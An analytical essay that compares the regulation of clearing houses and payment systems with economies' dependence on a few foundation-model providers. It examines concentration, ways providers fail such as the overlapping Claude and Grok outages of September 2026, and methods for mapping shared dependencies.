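# What Financial Market Infrastructure Regulation Teaches About Dependence on a Few Foundation Models

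## How clearing houses, payment systems and AI providers became points of dependence

Financial market infrastructure (FMI) is the set of systems through which many institutions clear, settle or record payments, securities or derivatives. Clearing transactions means working out who owes what to whom, and settling them means handing over the money or securities. Most people never deal with an FMI directly, but their banks do every working day, and a bank that loses access to one usually can't move the business elsewhere the same day. Regulators have therefore spent decades writing rules to keep these systems running.

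Much of the economy has since come to depend in a roughly similar way on a small number of AI providers. These companies develop and sell access to foundation models, which are large AI models that other firms can adapt to many tasks and build products on. How much of the financial rulebook would work for AI providers depends on what their users rely on and how they came to rely on it.

### What a large-value payment system does

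T2, the system for large euro payments, belongs to the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro countries). Each participating bank holds an account with its central bank. To pay €50 million to a bank in Madrid, a bank in Frankfurt sends an instruction to T2, which checks whether the Frankfurt bank's account holds enough money. If it does, T2 debits that account and credits the Madrid bank's at once, and the payment is final. If it doesn't, the payment waits in a queue, ordered by priority, until money comes in. T2 rejects any payment still queued at the end of the day. This method is called real-time gross settlement, and it settles each payment individually and in full.

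A bank can fund its payments from its account balance, from payments it receives during the day, or from an interest-free central bank overdraft, which it must back with collateral and repay by evening. It can send money on within a minute of receiving it, so the same euros can fund several payments in a day. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026), T2 settled 431,067 euro payments on an average day in 2025, worth €1,932.8 billion. At that rate, T2 moves a sum equal to the euro area's annual output in about eight working days. The American equivalent, Fedwire, moves more than $4.7 trillion a day, Business Wire reported in 2025. The Federal Reserve Board's *Fedwire Funds Services* describes its transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable".

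Banks reuse the money they receive to make their own payments, so a bank that doesn't receive an expected payment may be unable to pay others, and the problem can spread. Euro-area banks currently hold large reserves, which reduces this risk. The ECB found that they used the overdraft for less than 2% of the value they sent in 2025. But banks can't use their reserves to make payments through T2 if T2 stops working. A stoppage would also hurt their customers, since half of the payments in T2 are for less than €6,770, and many of these are urgent customer payments.

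Banks all use the same payment system because they want to settle in central bank money. That money exists only as entries in the central bank's books, so the central bank ends up running the system.

### What a clearing house does

A payment takes seconds, but a derivative, a contract whose value depends on an interest rate, a price or some other quantity, can run for years, and either side may fail before it ends. *Central Counterparty Clearing* (Steigerwald, 2013) gives the example of a dealer who buys 100 units from a hedge fund and sells 100 to a second dealer, which leaves the first dealer's position neutral. If the second dealer fails, the first must still buy from the hedge fund but has nobody to sell to. The hedge fund's safety therefore depends partly on the second dealer, a firm it may never have heard of.

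A clearing house, or central counterparty (CCP), takes the middle position in every trade. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that its members face it and not each other. The process runs like this:

1. Two members agree on a trade and submit it to the clearing house.
2. The original contract ends and two new ones replace it, one between the buyer and the clearing house, the other between the clearing house and the seller. Lawyers call this novation. (Under a different legal method, open offer, the clearing house steps in at the instant the two sides agree.)
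3. At least once a day the clearing house revalues every position at market prices. Members whose positions have lost value pay in the difference, called variation margin, and the clearing house passes it to those whose positions have gained.
4. Members also post collateral in advance, called initial margin, and contribute to a shared default fund.
5. If a member fails, the clearing house transfers the failed member's positions to other members or sells them off, and keeps paying everyone else in the meantime.

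A clearing house's purchases and sales match exactly, so it neither gains nor loses when prices move, as long as all members pay. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Counterparty Margin Frameworks* (2017) explains that the danger comes after a member fails, because the clearing house bears any further fall in the value of that member's positions until it has disposed of them. Margin, the default fund and the clearing house's own capital absorb that loss in a fixed order, which matters a great deal when planning for an AI provider that runs out of money.

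The risk that a trading partner fails remains, but it now runs through the clearing house, a single firm that is easier to watch and can demand collateral from everyone. Steigerwald also warns against overrating the gain in transparency. Some members are also the clearing house's settlement banks and emergency lenders, and the loans and uncleared trades between those members are as hard to see as before.

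### Why clearing gathers in one place

Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80. If each pays its debt separately, 270 changes hands. But A is due to pay 100 and receive 80, so it owes a net 20. B is due to receive 100 and pay 90, and C to receive 90 and pay 80, so each is owed a net 10. With multilateral netting, A makes a single payment of 20 to a clearing house, which pays 10 each to B and C.

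If C and A instead clear their debt of 80 at a rival clearing house, the first house can net only the debts of 100 and 90. A must then pay the first house the full 100, and C must pay 80 at the second. Together the three firms must pay 180 instead of 20, although their debts haven't changed. Each firm therefore has a strong reason to clear where the others already do, and a new clearing house may be the more expensive choice even if its fees are lower.

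Banks were netting what they owed each other long before derivatives were important. The Banque de France (2023) describes seven Scottish banks that set up a clearing house in Edinburgh and calculated their net balances every day. It also describes banks in the north of England that by 1826 were meeting weekly to do much the same. The Chicago Board of Trade created a clearing house for futures contracts in 1883, which collected margin but did not yet act as the counterparty to both buyer and seller.

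*Central clearing*, a 2015 article from the Bank for International Settlements, named high fixed costs as a second force towards concentration and reported that two clearing houses handled nearly 60% of the volume in the official statistics for 2014. Some products are far more concentrated. Euro overnight swaps exchange a fixed interest rate for the average overnight rate, and Clarus' *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share* shows that LCH in London cleared €41.2 trillion of them in the first quarter of 2026, against €2.4 trillion at Eurex in Frankfurt. Since mid-2025 an EU rule has required certain firms to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the Union. Eurex's share of euro interest-rate swaps, taking two main types together, rose from 3.6% to 6.9% in a year, and Clarus thinks the rule probably helped, but the overwhelming majority of the business did not move. Regulators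 who try to spread out a concentrated market by rule should probably expect a shift of about this size when netting favours concentration.

### How governments added to the concentration

Before 2008 most derivatives were over-the-counter (OTC) contracts, which two parties arrange directly rather than on an exchange. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, clearing houses kept working and soon transferred or closed the positions of Lehman's clients. Markets without clearing did much worse. At their Pittsburgh summit in 2009, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, agreed that all standardised OTC derivatives should go through clearing houses and that uncleared contracts should face higher capital requirements.

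The policy achieved its immediate aim. In 2009 clearing houses handled somewhat over a quarter of outstanding derivatives by notional amount, the sum on which a contract's payments are calculated. By the end of 2025 the share was 78.8% for interest-rate derivatives and 70.2% for credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026). These shares are somewhat too high because novation turns one cleared trade between two dealers into two contracts, and both can be counted. If every cleared contract had been double-counted, the true shares would be 64.9% and 54.0%, which ISDA gives as minimum estimates.

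The evidence that clearing houses made the financial system safer is encouraging but far from decisive. *Central clearing* includes a statistical test on 583 banks in Europe and the United States. Banks in countries where more business went through clearing houses before the crisis were less likely to see a sharp rise in their risk of default between 2007 and 2009. But countries with a lot of clearing may differ in other ways that the test could not fully account for. The protective effect was also weaker where the clearing houses handled derivatives, which is awkward for the G20 policy because governments later pushed more derivatives business into clearing houses.

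Clearing can also work well until it suddenly fails. A well-funded clearing house absorbs the failure of a member or two. Once losses exceed the money it has collected in advance, it must call on the surviving members for more, probably on a day when they are short of cash themselves. The links that had protected those members then begin to carry losses to them. Steigerwald notes that the mandate meant clearing houses had to become "bulletproof", which they had not always been.

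### The international standards and their legal force

The main attempt to make the concentration safe is the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures (PFMI), a set of 24 standards issued in April 2012. They come from a committee of central banks (CPSS, renamed CPMI in 2014) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets. The BIS press release of the same day, *New standards for financial market infrastructures issued by CPSS-IOSCO*, presents them partly as support for the G20's clearing mandate.

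The BIS's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012) sets standards for all systemically important payment systems, clearing houses, securities settlement systems, central securities depositories (which hold securities and record who owns them) and trade repositories (which keep records of derivatives trades). These standards replaced three narrower sets from 2001 and 2004 and raised the minimum requirements.

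Three kinds of rule in and around the PFMI are of most interest for AI:

- Resilience standards require an FMI to withstand disruptions and to return to service quickly, with two hours as the target for critical systems.
- Recovery plans set out in advance how an FMI would survive a severe loss while it keeps its critical services running.
- Access and interoperability rules oblige an FMI to admit firms on fair, published terms and to use common communication standards, so that its systems can work with those of others.

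The PFMI become legally binding only through national or EU rules. The two committees cannot fine anyone, and their members promised only to "strive to adopt" the standards by the end of 2012. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets a council of regulators designate a company as a systemically important utility. In 2012 the council designated CLS Bank, which settles foreign-exchange trades, and so brought it under the Federal Reserve's Regulation HH. As CLS's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* explains, the company must therefore publish an account of its rules and procedures. It updates its disclosure against the PFMI at least every two years. In the euro area, an ECB regulation plays a similar role for payment systems. Its Article 17, for instance, requires the operator of T2 to monitor how much traffic comes from institutions that reach the system only through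 another bank.

This arrangement lets countries agree on what makes a system safe without agreeing on a common regulator. But it also means the standards bind only where a national authority has the power to apply them and chooses to use it.

### Foundation models and their supply chain

A developer makes a foundation model by training it on very large amounts of text, images or other data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to answer a request is called inference.

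The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so customers can run copies themselves. The provider of a closed model keeps control of the weights, and a customer's software sends each request to the provider through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which programs exchange requests and answers. If the provider stops answering, the customer has no copy of the model to run. Like a bank connected to T2, the customer depends on a service that has to work each time it is used.

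An AI provider depends on other companies. When a hospital uses an AI tool to summarise a doctor's notes, the tool may come from one firm, the model from another, the data centre from a third and the chips from a fourth. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide this supply chain into five layers.

| Layer | What it supplies | Concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
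| Hardware | Specialised chips for training and inference | Nvidia held over 90% of the market |
| Cloud | Data centres for rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google held nearly three-quarters |
| Training data | Text, images, audio and video | Less concentrated, but moving towards firms with their own user data |
| Foundation models | Models that others can adapt | Over 300 models, with a handful of firms dominant |
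| Applications | Chatbots, coding assistants and other products | Many products, though ChatGPT held 60% of the chatbot market |

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, that three companies hold roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. The difference from the earlier estimate may come from the method of counting as much as from any real change. Either way, two AI providers that compete for customers may rent from the same cloud company, and very probably buy chips from the same supplier.

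### Why few companies reach the frontier

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the fullest economic account of the model layer. Training a model is a large expense that the developer pays once, however many people use the model. Adapting it to a particular use and answering each request cost far less. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is $130 per customer for a company with one million customers, but $1.30 for a company with a hundred million. The larger company can charge less or spend the difference on a better model. Because the same model can check computer code and plan holidays, the company can also attract customers from many industries at once.

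The cost of training has also risen quickly, with spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripling each year over the period that Korinek and Vipra examine. Suppose, as an invented example, that customers pay AI providers $60 billion a year more than it costs to answer their requests, and that staying at the frontier costs each company $10 billion a year. The market can then support six companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples and the surplus doesn't change, it can support only two. If the surplus also triples, it can support six again. Korinek and Vipra see a growing push towards natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several), but they don't claim to know whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

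Even a well-funded newcomer to AI development faces obstacles. Very few companies make advanced chips, and new factories are slow and expensive to build, so the newcomer may still have to wait for hardware. Skilled researchers tend to go where the computing power is. A leading company can also use its best internal models to speed up work on the next ones, and if that advantage compounds, the followers may never catch up.

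The strongest evidence against all this is how the market changed while the two economists were writing. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a single leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular user ranking, and xAI, founded in March 2023, was in third place. Prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. Gambacorta and Shreeti also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained a competitive model for much less than GPT-4 had cost.

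During 2024 Anthropic and Google each took first place on that ranking for a time before OpenAI regained it. Gambacorta and Shreeti count over 300 foundation models but name only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as dominant. The lead changed often, but within a group that very few companies could afford to join, which fits the cost argument reasonably well.

The use of AI models is more concentrated than the technical ability to make them. Brookings, citing researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech, reports that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. It attributes this to customers building their software around one provider's API and then finding it costly to leave. When OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on them faced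 expensive migrations. The piece began as a speech in favour of open markets, and some customers surely stay with closed models because they prefer them. But the cost of moving can still keep a customer dependent on one provider when several good ones exist.

### Concentration by law and concentration by cost

Clearing was already concentrated because of netting, and governments then concentrated it further by law. Hospitals, banks and software firms adopted foundation models because the models were useful, without any government telling them to. They had few suppliers to choose from because frontier models are so expensive to make.

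Regulators have less leverage over AI providers than over clearing houses. When the law requires a firm to clear its trades, it can also specify which clearing houses qualify, and a regulator can make its approval conditional on margin, staffing or a recovery plan. AI providers need no comparable approval to acquire customers, so the authority to impose such conditions has to come from elsewhere.

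AI is the easier case in another respect, because using two providers carries no penalty like the one in the netting example, where splitting the trades between two clearing houses raised the bill from 20 to 180. As Korinek and Vipra point out, a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people's use of ChatGPT. A customer that divides its work between two providers does have to connect to and test both, and the economy pays for two training runs. Whether the customer is any safer depends on whether the two providers rent space in the same data centre.

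## Work out which failures matter

Regulators wrote many of the rules for clearing houses for the case where a member fails to pay and the clearing house can't cover the loss. Such a rule may do nothing for a hospital whose AI tool stops responding. An official who wants to apply one of these rules to AI therefore has to know how clearing houses have failed and how AI providers fail.

### Clearing houses that could not pay

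Clearing houses have rarely failed. The best-known cases are Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. In each case, prices moved a long way, members couldn't pay, and the clearing house had collected too little from them beforehand.

The Paris clearing house, the Caisse de Liquidation, handled sugar futures. World sugar prices roughly quadrupled during 1974, peaked in November and then fell sharply. A trading firm called Nataf had bet very heavily on rising prices and could not meet its margin calls when they fell. The economists Vincent Bignon and Guillaume Vuillemey studied the archives and found that the clearing house had not contained the growth of Nataf's position. Once Nataf was in trouble, the clearing house also had reason to gamble. It would lose heavily if it closed the trades at market prices, so it had the same interest as Nataf in avoiding those prices.

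In Kuala Lumpur, six brokers defaulted on about US$70 million after a squeeze in palm oil futures. (In a squeeze, a trader buys more contracts than sellers can easily deliver against, which forces the sellers to buy contracts back at high prices.) A government task force later criticised the clearing house's officials for doing nothing between the first signs of the squeeze and the defaults. It attributed their inaction to inexperience.

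In Hong Kong's futures market, the exchange ran trading, a separate clearing company monitored positions, and a third company, the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation, guaranteed the trades with HK$15 million of capital. On 19 October 1987 the stock index fell by 11%. The stock and futures exchanges closed for the rest of the week, and when they reopened on 26 October the index fell by another third. The government and private institutions arranged a HK$2 billion loan for the corporation, and then a second facility of the same size. The corporation drew about HK$1.8 billion, 120 times its capital. An official review under Ian Hay Davison criticised this split because the company that bore the losses did not control the monitoring.

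In all of these cases the market's systems could still run, but the clearing house's promise to pay failed. Margin and default funds exist to support that promise. An AI provider makes no such promise, so the rules on them have little relevance to it. The supervisory mistakes are more relevant. Officials in Kuala Lumpur could see the danger and did not act, and in Hong Kong the company at risk depended on somebody else to watch for it. An AI provider that rents its data centre can similarly depend on the owner to watch for danger.

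### A stoppage at CME

CME Group runs one of the world's largest futures exchanges and clears the trades itself. On the evening of Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago. CME had sold the building to CyrusOne, a data-centre company, in 2016 and had rented space there since. CME halted trading in futures on shares, government bonds, oil and gold, and on its currency platform. Futures trading resumed the next morning, more than ten hours later. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it because it at first expected a short interruption.

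The visible damage was to trading. Open contracts stayed in force, and no member defaulted because of the halt. But their holders couldn't close or adjust them on CME and had no live CME prices to value them. A much longer halt in a falling market could have disrupted clearing too, because a clearing house needs prices to calculate margin and a working market in which to sell a defaulted member's positions.

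The PFMI's two-hour recovery target covers clearing houses but not trading platforms. So a company can run both a system that the strictest standard covers and one that it doesn't, and a stoppage in the uncovered system may hurt users most. CME's case also resembles an AI outage much more closely than Hong Kong's does, because nobody ran out of money and the trouble began with a supplier's cooling equipment.

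### Five ways an AI provider can fail its users

- It stops. Requests return errors, or nothing at all, and any product built on the model stops too.
- It keeps running but gives wrong or worse answers. Users may not notice for weeks, as happened with some of Claude's answers in 2025, and many of them may act on the same mistake.
- It changes or retires a model. A customer has usually tested its software with one version, and the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. Developers who had built on GPT-3.5 had this problem.
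- Law, politics or the provider's own policy cuts users off. A government may order it, or the provider may close accounts that it thinks break its terms, while the service works normally for everyone else.
- It runs out of money. The provider can no longer pay for computing power or staff, and the service shuts down or passes to a new owner.

These failures give users very different amounts of warning. An outage usually gives none. A provider can announce a model's retirement months ahead, and a company that is short of cash often shows signs for several quarters. Wrong answers are the hardest to plan for because the service appears to work normally while they cause damage.

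Financial failure may look remote for the largest providers at the moment, but Anthropic can keep buying computing power on the scale it has committed to only if its customers pay it much more than they do now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, which shows $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. That figure overstates what Anthropic is bound to pay, because it can cancel at least some of the contracts.

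### The outages of 3 September 2026

Most failures that users experience are outages, and the clearest recent case involved several providers. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began to fail within eighty minutes of one another. That morning, Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway*, "Outages are common, but it's unusual for all three to go down at once."

Claude had problems first. Notebookcheck reports that one model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a 19-minute fault from 12:37 UTC. At 13:26 Anthropic logged a much wider fault, which affected seven models and reached the website, the API, the coding tool Claude Code and the work assistant Claude Cowork. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the repair through Anthropic's status log. The company had identified the cause by 13:41, within 15 minutes of logging the fault, but did not deploy the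 fix until 16:06, almost two and a half hours later.

Grok failed at 13:30. Its developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is part of SpaceX. The outage took down Grok's website, phone apps and API, as well as the version inside the social network X. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, it lasted three hours and 37 minutes, the longest of the day.

More than an hour later, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex from about 14:43 to 15:17, and another period of errors followed. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google's cloud records, and Downdetector, a website where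 people report problems with online services, received only around 500 reports about Gemini.

| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with later errors resolved by 16:55 | A routing error |
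| Gemini | User complaints only | – | None, as Google acknowledged no incident |

A company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup could have switched at 13:26 and worked normally for over an hour. It might then have had neither service for 34 minutes. A company with Grok as its backup would have had almost no time to switch, and both services stayed impaired until Claude recovered.

### Who else was using the Memphis data centre

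SpaceXAI's outage seems to have affected other companies as well as Grok's users. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company apologised to Grok's users for an outage at "our Memphis compute center" and also to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong, and Musk promised only "corrective action".

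Anthropic was certainly renting computing power in Memphis. In May 2026 it announced, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, an agreement to use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) places Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to SpaceX's filing to investors, quoted by Willison (2026), the deal also covers a second site, Colossus II, and the price is $1.25 billion a month. Weinberg and Wayt, in *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX's IPO Filing*, place Colossus II in Memphis too.

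The circumstantial case that the Memphis fault brought down Claude is strong. Anthropic rented space in Memphis, Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, Anthropic blamed infrastructure, and SpaceXAI apologised to companies that rent from it. But Anthropic has not named an outside supplier as the cause, and it also runs Claude on chips at Amazon and Google, so the loss of one site need not have disrupted so many models. Claude's errors also appear in the logs a few minutes before Grok's, although the start times on status pages are often approximate. A shared cause still seems more likely than a coincidence.

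ChatGPT's fault was probably separate. It started over an hour later, and OpenAI traced the first part to its own routing. Cornelißen mentions reports blaming Microsoft's Azure cloud and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, but considers them unproven. CircleID says the news site Ars Technica checked both companies' status pages that day and found no major incident reported. People who had lost access to Claude may also have moved to ChatGPT and added to its load, though OpenAI has not described this.

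Neither company has publicly confirmed a link between the Claude and Grok outages, so a customer who wants two independent providers can't check whether they are independent, even after both have failed. The customer would also have to keep checking, because the rental contracts change quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by late October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after January and March 2027. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Google rents computing power from SpaceX as well, so SpaceX now supplies two of the AI providers it competes with.

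*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for its own models. SpaceX had delays when it connected the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the building had an ageing network and several generations of chips. If Grok ran mainly on other sites, a fault inside Colossus 1 alone would not easily explain both outages, but a fault at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rented capacity, might. An investigator would need to know which building failed and what each company was running there, and SpaceXAI's statement did not include either.

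### What user complaints can and can't measure

The broadest evidence on how often AI services fail comes from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes Ookla's study, which covers 471 days of American data, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, and 3.72 million user reports. It includes four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and two cloud services (AWS and Microsoft Azure).

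Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of reports per day for the whole period. The four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A date on which two services passed that threshold counts twice.

Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. The method doesn't support the conclusion that Claude was about twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. Claude had almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, when its use grew sharply. Those near-empty months make up about 195 of the 471 days and pull the median down to the level of one of Claude's quietest days since July. A threshold of ten times that median is therefore low for a service that has grown so much.

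ChatGPT has the opposite problem, because it had so many users throughout that complaints arrived every day and only an enormous event could exceed ten times the median. It had some such events, including four of the five largest days for any AI service, one of which drew roughly 68,000 reports in December 2025. Yet its median number of reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, despite the growth of Codex, which suggests that it had become more reliable.

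The number of complaints also depends on how many people use a service and who they are. On 3 September, ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports in the United States at its peak and Claude roughly 1,400, according to Notebookcheck, although Claude's main fault lasted five times as long as OpenAI's routing error. A failed API call doesn't automatically produce a complaint, so the business uses that a regulator cares about most may hardly appear in the data.

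The providers' own records are a useful check, and they show a far smaller gap than 39 bad days to two. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises companies on data centres, cites Anthropic's figure of about 99.05% availability for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, which the institute considers substandard for business software. Notebookcheck found that OpenAI reported 99.64% for ChatGPT, which would be just under eight hours over 90 days. The comparison is rough because the periods and products differ and each company decides for itself what counts as downtime.

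Ookla's rise from six to 51 is thus weak evidence that AI services became eight times less reliable, and better evidence that many more people now notice when they fail. The study also reports failures in the cloud services that AI services run on. In October 2025, a database fault at AWS and a fault in the Azure service that directs web traffic also disrupted AI services. A regulator who wants to know how reliable providers are would learn more by requiring outage records in a common format than by counting complaints.

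### Which financial failures are comparable

Each of the five failures has some counterpart in finance, though the match is closer for some than for others.

| AI provider's failure | Nearest financial counterpart | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stops | CME's cooling failure, or a stoppage at T2 | No payments fall due through the provider, and some users can switch |
| It gives wrong or worse answers | A clearing house that calculates margin wrongly | Members can check a margin call against their own figures, but many AI answers have no such check |
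| It changes or retires a model | A clearing house that changes its rules or stops clearing a product | The clearing house needs published rules, while the AI provider largely sets its own notice period |
| Law, politics or policy cuts users off | A clearing house that suspends a member, or sanctions that exclude a bank | The clearing house must apply published access terms |
| It runs out of money | Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong | Users mostly lose a service and not money that the provider owes them |

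The counterparts are only a starting point, because failures that look alike can need different rules. Four questions help decide whether a particular financial rule would work for an AI provider.

1. Does the harm come from stopping or from error?
2. Does the provider hold users' money or obligations?
3. Can users switch in time?
4. Can an authority reach the provider?

Outages and errors can call for opposite responses. If a hospital's scheduling tool goes down, the provider should restore it as fast as possible, but if a tool has started to recommend the wrong doses, the provider should probably turn it off. A rule that rewards only a quick return to service could lead a company to restart a model before it understands the fault.

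The question about money separates rules that share out trading losses, which mostly won't transfer to AI, from rules that keep a service running, which may. An AI provider may hold prepaid credits, but its customers don't owe each other money through it. They mostly stand to lose work, data and software built for one company's model.

How fast users must be able to switch depends on what they are doing. A programmer who loses Claude for three hours can write code by hand, but an emergency call centre that sorts calls with the same model may have only minutes. For each important use, the official therefore has to compare the time a switch takes with the time before serious harm begins, and find out whether the replacement depends on the same building as the original. Anyone who moved from Claude to Grok on 3 September would still have had no service, however quickly they switched.

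Finally, a rule works only if some authority can enforce it against the company that causes the failure. A financial regulator can give orders to a clearing house it licenses. It may have no such power over an AI provider in another country, or over that provider's most important supplier, which may be a rocket company that rents out data centres.

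## Map the dependence and choose whom to oversee

Before an authority can give useful orders to a company that rents out data centres, it has to find out which important services would stop if one of those data centres failed. Nobody has a complete record of which important services depend on AI models. A clearing house knows its members because each one signs its rules and posts collateral, but an AI provider may not know that a customer has built the provider's model into software for an ambulance service.

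### Start from the service and work down

An official could list the AI providers and count their customers, but a count treats a holiday planner and an emergency call centre as equals. It works better to start from the services that people can't do without:

1. List the services whose interruption would cause serious harm, and estimate how long each could stop before the harm begins.
2. For each service, find the software that calls a foundation model, and record the model and version. The software often comes from another firm, so that firm has to disclose which models it uses.
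3. Record how requests reach the model. A bank can use Claude through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon's cloud, and one route may work while the other is down.
4. Identify the clouds, data centres and network services that could stop the model if they failed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the backup.

Here is an invented map of three services.

| Service | Time before serious harm | Main model | Backup |
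| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting emergency calls | Minutes | Provider A, at site 1 | Provider B, at site 1 |
| A bank's fraud checks | An hour | Provider B, at site 2 | Provider C, at site 3 |
| An insurer's claims letters | Days | Provider A, at site 1 | None |

The insurer has one provider and no backup, the worst arrangement by number of suppliers, but it can wait for days if that provider fails. The call centre has two providers but would lose both if site 1 failed. Site 1 is a common dependency, a component that apparently separate providers all rely on. As with Claude and Grok in September, the customer can't check this itself, but an authority that collected both providers' records could see it at once.

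A real map would be messier, because a large AI provider moves work between sites as demand changes. The official therefore needs to know which failures would stop a service, and this matters more than where the service is running today. If provider A can move everything from site 1 to another site within a minute, a failure at site 1 is much less of a worry.

### Why counting suppliers misleads

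Suppose that two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, which is about 44 hours a year. If their faults are independent, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year:

0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 13 minutes

Now suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each provider's downtime comes from a component they share. When that component fails, both providers are down, which adds up to 0.1% of the year, or 8.76 hours. Their other faults, at 0.4% each, overlap by chance for about another eight minutes. The total is nearly nine hours, about 40 times as long as before.

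If each provider is down for a fraction *p* of the time, and a shared component is down for a fraction *s* of the time and takes both providers down with it, they are down together for roughly *s* + (*p* − *s*)² of the time. When *p* and *s* are small, the squared term is tiny, so joint downtime depends mostly on the shared component. A shared component that fails for only 13 minutes a year can double the joint downtime of two otherwise independent providers.

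Adding a third provider hardly helps if it depends on the same component as the first two. If all three were independent, the third would cut joint downtime from 13 minutes a year to about four seconds, but when they share the component it cuts only about eight minutes from nearly nine hours. The customer would gain far more by moving one of its two existing providers off the shared site, if it could.

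None of this would show in the providers' published availability, because every provider in the example reports 99.5%. If an authority requires outage records, they should therefore give the cause of each fault as well as its times. Even the times alone would help. The Claude and Grok outages of September 2026 overlapped for about two and three-quarter hours, and two independent providers with 0.5% downtime each would take more than twelve years to accumulate that much overlap.

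The arithmetic also leaves out the extra load when a failed provider's customers all move to another, so a map of buildings and suppliers probably underestimates joint failures.

### What financial authorities propose to measure

The most detailed list of measurements is in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The report proposes indicators in five areas, of which these are the most useful for a map.

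| Area | Examples of indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Third-party relationships | Share of AI applications that outside firms supply, and share that use pre-trained models |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services, and AI services that appear in banks' recovery plans |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers |
| Substitutability | Cost of switching, time needed to switch, and number of competitive alternatives |
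| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI |

The FSB counts a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a financial institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The same model can therefore be critical to one bank but not to another, and its status can change as a bank finds new uses for it. The list includes incident notifications but no measure of how often two providers fail together, though authorities could calculate one from those notifications.

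Authorities are far from collecting all this. In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. The authorities mostly asked financial firms how many AI applications they used and who had made them, and generally did not survey AI providers. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was evaluating substitutability in depth.

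The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have some of the best public data on this dependence. The FSB reports that in their 2024 survey, the top three model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. In the 2026 survey, outside firms supplied 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% two years earlier, and 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

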